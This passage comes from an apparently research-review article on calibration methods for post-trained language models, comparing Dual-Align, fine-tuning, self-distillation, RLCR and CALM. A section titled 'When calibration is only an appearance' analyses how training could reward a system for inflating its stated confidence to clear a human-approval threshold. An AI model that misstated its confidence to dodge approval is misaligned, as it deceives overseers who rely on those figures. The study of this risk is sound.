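Tests that removed parts of Dual-Align give some evidence about whether the explanation behind it is right. For Llama on MMLU, matching only the final probabilities left an ECE of 0.103, matching only the spread left 0.061, and matching both left 0.029. But finding the right layer for each question made little difference. Always starting three-quarters of the way through the network gave 0.028, while the full method scored 0.029 in one published table and 0.024 in another.

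Luo and colleagues' interpretation of the entropy is also doubtful. They take a low value to mean that the assistant settles on an answer early and then stays equally confident. But by their formula, a logit that stayed constant across layers would give the highest possible entropy. A low value means that the logit is much larger at one or a few layers than at the others. Their mathematical argument doesn't show that their interpretation is right, because it assumes that the base model's entropy determines how much the assistant's confidence needs correcting.

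The layer analysis, though complicated, produces only one number, the temperature. The results are good evidence that a base model can help choose that number without an answer key, but much weaker evidence about what post-training does inside the network.

### Further tuning

Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which preference training makes a model put nearly all the probability on the preferred answer, and the model then does the same on factual questions. The RLHF optimum predicts this kind of collapse when $\beta$ is low. To restore calibration, they use calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model further with a loss that also targets calibration.

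Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, compared the 2025 paper's repair with a newer method of their own. Four of the five authors had also worked on the 2025 paper, so their only obvious reason to underrate the older method was wanting the new one to do better. They used four models that had gone through RLHF or DPO, and a mixture of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and two science tests.

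Calibration-aware fine-tuning on 2,000 questions from the mixture raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.7% for a Llama model and from 44.7% to 56.4% for Vicuna 7B, but ECE was about 0.24 for all four models. Temperature scaling alone gave an ECE between 0.02 and 0.06 on the same kind of questions, without changing accuracy. A developer who has labelled questions from the right field could therefore fine-tune for accuracy and then fit a temperature, although Jin and colleagues did not test that combination.

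The comparison doesn't rule out preference collapse as the cause. All four models had already gone through preference training, and a fix can fail for many reasons. A better test would compare copies of one model, some trained on preference data where raters nearly all agreed and others on data where raters were more evenly divided.

#### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

*Know When You're Wrong* reports a much larger improvement in its self-distillation experiment. The researchers trained the model on 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks. The targets were the correct labels for the four classification tasks and the model's own correct answers for mathematics and trivia (hence "self-distillation"). They also trained the model to reply "Yes" or "No" to "Is this answer correct?"

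Confidence was the probability of the chosen label or, for free-text answers, the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

| Further training | Average accuracy | AUROC | ECE | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 54.2% |
| Supervised, with self-distillation | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 | 52.5% |
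| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 | 54.4% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 | 53.3% |

Unlike adjusting the temperature, this training improved discrimination as well as calibration. On trivia questions in the middle of its confidence range, the original model was almost 100% confident but right 45% of the time. On a similar group of questions, the supervised model was 46% confident and right 44% of the time.

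Training the model on its own answers limited the damage to its abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems was 92.5% before this training. It fell to 83.1% after training on the original written solutions, but rose to 94.6% after training on the model's own correct solutions. TriviaQA accuracy still fell by 1.7 points.

The paper attributes the difference between the methods to their objectives, and the results are compatible with that. But the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" is too strong, because both lowered ECE and only DPO lowered AUROC.

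DPO also had a poor chance to learn on two of the tasks, GSM8K and TriviaQA, because the rejected reply in each pair was an empty string. Those pairs taught the model to prefer a correct answer to an empty one rather than to a wrong one. GRPO rewarded the model's "Yes" or "No" judgment of an answer only according to whether the judgment was right, so the model had no reason to keep the probability of "Yes" near 0.6 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

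The improvement also helps a system decide when to look up documents. In one test, the system did so only when the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the supervised model looked up documents for 58% of questions and gained 18.8 of the 19.8 percentage points available from always looking them up. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of look-ups only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the model's confidences were close to 0 or 1.

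### Changing what the reward pays for

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) tested an early reward-based method for improving factuality rather than calibration. Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, ranked them automatically by estimated factuality, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. They estimated factuality either from reference texts or from the model's own confidence in its claims. At 7 billion parameters, the trained model's error rate was 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions.

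That comparison does not separate the effect of the factuality ranking from the effects of every other difference between their training and Meta's. The later FLAME experiments tested a similar change on its own. Training on fact-checked pairs alone reduced false claims but made the model less helpful.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCR, which has the model state its confidence after its answer and adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for being correct.

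Suppose that an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and that the model states a confidence $q$. Under a right-or-wrong reward, it earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is $p$ whatever the value of $q$. Nothing in the reward favours a true statement of confidence over a false one. With the Brier penalty, the expected reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] + (1-p)\big[0-q^2\big] = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

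The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. If $p$ is 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 for a confidence of 1. The highest possible average reward, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The formula has to keep the reward for correctness, because the Brier penalty alone would favor deliberately wrong answers given with no confidence. Such an answer would earn 0, while an answer with an honest confidence of 0.6 would earn −0.24 on average.

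However, the incentive to state confidence exactly is weak. At $p=0.6$, a confidence of 0.5 earns 0.35, only 0.01 less than the best possible. Small errors in the grading program, or a slight preference for confident wording elsewhere in training, could outweigh that difference.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improved calibration without reducing accuracy, but Ma and colleagues found it somewhat less accurate than ordinary RLVR.

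#### Rewarding a model for declining

Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning, presented at ICLR 2026, rewards the model for declining to answer when it is unlikely to be right. This turns the grading proposal of Kalai and colleagues into a training objective. In one comparison, a model with 4 billion parameters did better than GPT-5 on how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a model can decline. The comparison did not show that the small model could solve more problems.

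Learning to decline questions can improve a small model's ratio of right to wrong answers much more than a large model's. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions right and learns to decline 60 of the 70 it would get wrong. Its ratio rises sevenfold, from 0.43 to 3. If a large model gets 80 right and declines 5 of the other 20, its ratio rises by only a third, from 4 to 5.3, but it still gives 50 more right answers than the small model.

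Either could be the better choice. For questions about drug doses, 10 wrong answers may be preferable to 15, even with many more refusals. A student revising for an exam would probably find the large model more useful. Comparing the full counts of right, wrong and declined answers would let each user decide.

### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

If post-training only sharpens probabilities by a fixed amount, one temperature should work for every set of questions. Jin and colleagues tested this by using Alpaca, the dataset of general instructions, to apply each repair, and then evaluating the models on the mixture of multiple-choice questions.

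| Model | ECE, no repair | Temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration on exam questions worse for two of the four models. This is evidence against a single fixed amount of sharpening, but the test was harsh because the exam questions differ from Alpaca in the form of the answer as well as the subject. A temperature fitted on multiple-choice questions about history might carry over better to multiple-choice questions about medicine.

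Jin and colleagues' method, CALM, gives each token in the vocabulary its own scale and shift instead of using one temperature for all tokens. It sets these values to spread out the probabilities on held-out questions. At the same time, it trains the model's weights to predict the training answers with those adjustments applied. This is meant to keep the predictions from becoming too vague to be useful.

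It reduced ECE for all four models, but its effect on accuracy varied. Vicuna's accuracy hardly changed, Llama's fell from 66.8% to 64.5%, and Mistral's fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Llama also lost 5.8 points on average across five standard tests of language ability. Jin and colleagues had allowed for such losses by choosing the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy. Results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs.

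CALM looks better on free-text questions. The researchers trained on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on TriviaQA, using semantic confidence as the measure. The average calibration error was 0.067 with CALM, 0.111 with calibration-aware fine-tuning and 0.085 with neither. Accuracy with CALM was at least as high as that of the original models. Most of the gain came from Vicuna and Mistral.

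In the self-distillation experiment, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same seven tasks, so the results can't show whether the gains extend to other tasks. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each question set. Before temperature scaling, all three of their assistants had higher ECE on MedMCQA than on MMLU, so a temperature fitted on MMLU might leave the assistants overconfident on medical questions.

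### When calibration is only an appearance

A method can also lower ECE by making a model worse, so a lower ECE alone doesn't show that the method worked. When Jin and colleagues removed the link between the two parts of CALM, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.092, but its accuracy fell to 25.8%, about the same as random guessing among four options.

Training could also push a capable model towards misleading confidence. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider a system that states its confidence before acting and needs human approval unless that confidence reaches a threshold. They prove that if the most useful action sometimes has too low a chance of success to meet the threshold, the system can't always choose that action, state its true confidence *and* act without approval.

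This impossibility follows almost directly from the set-up. If the best treatment has a 70% chance of success and the threshold is 90%, an honest system has to ask for approval or choose another treatment. The more informative result concerns incentives. Suppose that training rewards both calibration, through the Brier score, and successful autonomous action. The system then earns more by inflating its confidence to the threshold $c$ whenever

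$$w_A R > w_C\,(c-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the true chance of success, $R$ is the task reward after approval, and $w_A$ and $w_C$ are the weights on autonomy and calibration. In the treatment example, the squared gap is 0.04. With equal weights, any task reward above 0.04 makes a false 90% more profitable than an honest 70%.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Approval depends on the stated confidence, and the system gains from approval.
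- Some of the best available actions fall below the threshold.
- The overseer can't observe the true chance of success.
- Training comes close to the policy with the highest reward, which Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved for every training method.

RLCR alone doesn't meet the first assumption because its reward doesn't depend on approval, so the argument doesn't predict that RLCR teaches inflated confidence. The argument would apply if a developer combined RLCR with a reward for completing tasks without asking for help. Lovén and colleagues support their theory with an experiment that selects among several sampled replies, which is a less direct test than training a model with such a reward.

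Inflation can be slow to detect. By one formula, about 150 similar cases are enough to detect inflation of 20 percentage points with error rates of at most 5%, and about 2,400 are enough to detect inflation of 5 points. A hospital might never see that many cases of one rare disease.

Confidence scores can be misleading and still pass a calibration test, no matter how many cases the hospital collects. Suppose that half of a system's decisions have a 95% chance of being right, the other half have a 75% chance, and the approval threshold is 80%. If the system states 85% every time, its ECE is zero, but every decision is approved, including the 75% half that an overseer should have stopped. An AUROC of 0.5 would reveal the problem.

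Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate model, which is not rewarded for approval, state the confidence. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it only works if the second model has the information needed to judge the answer. In the study by Du, Wang and colleagues, the model that rated answers about medical images lacked that information because it could only process text.

### Trials on medical data

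Of these methods, Dual-Align and DACA have the clearest medical results, because Luo and colleagues report MedMCQA separately. However, they tested general assistants, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on a model fine-tuned for medicine. The base model might be a poor reference for facts learned during that fine-tuning.

Factuality tuning reduced errors in answers to medical questions. Jin and colleagues included MedMCQA in their mixture but did not report its score separately, so their paper gives no distinct medical result for CALM or calibration-aware fine-tuning. The self-distillation experiment did not use a medical dataset, and the comparison of DCPO with RLCR covered mathematics and programming.

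Methods that correct a finished model's confidence have been tried more often in medicine. Temperature scaling worked on Arabic and English exam questions, and Platt scaling on questions about images. A hospital could try these methods first because they need labelled cases but no retraining. However, they do little for discrimination. The self-distillation method would be a good candidate for the next medical trial, because it raised AUROC and needs only questions whose answers someone can check.

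### Reporting calibration in every evaluation

Developers have little reason to adopt these methods of restoring calibration if nobody measures it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3. For all nine, the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who wrote the paper, present this as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases.

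They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, with a leaderboard column for it, and that reviewers of research papers treat a missing score as a flaw in method, like leaving out basic training settings. For most current benchmarks this would take little work, since a calibration score needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. Scoring long free-text answers is harder because researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for them.

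Under the proposal, researchers would also state which kind of confidence they measured, because a good score for token confidence is little evidence that a patient can rely on a chatbot's claim to be "90% sure".

If only ECE were reported, a model could score well by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score doesn't have this weakness. They consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the confidence figures are right. But AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and a doctor who can check only a few answers needs a good ranking.

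Developers could also fit a temperature on questions from the benchmark itself. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that this would produce an excellent calibration score in the new column but might make calibration worse elsewhere. Leaderboards could guard against this by requiring developers to finalize any correction before they see the test's subject area, and by publishing accuracy, the Brier score and AUROC together.
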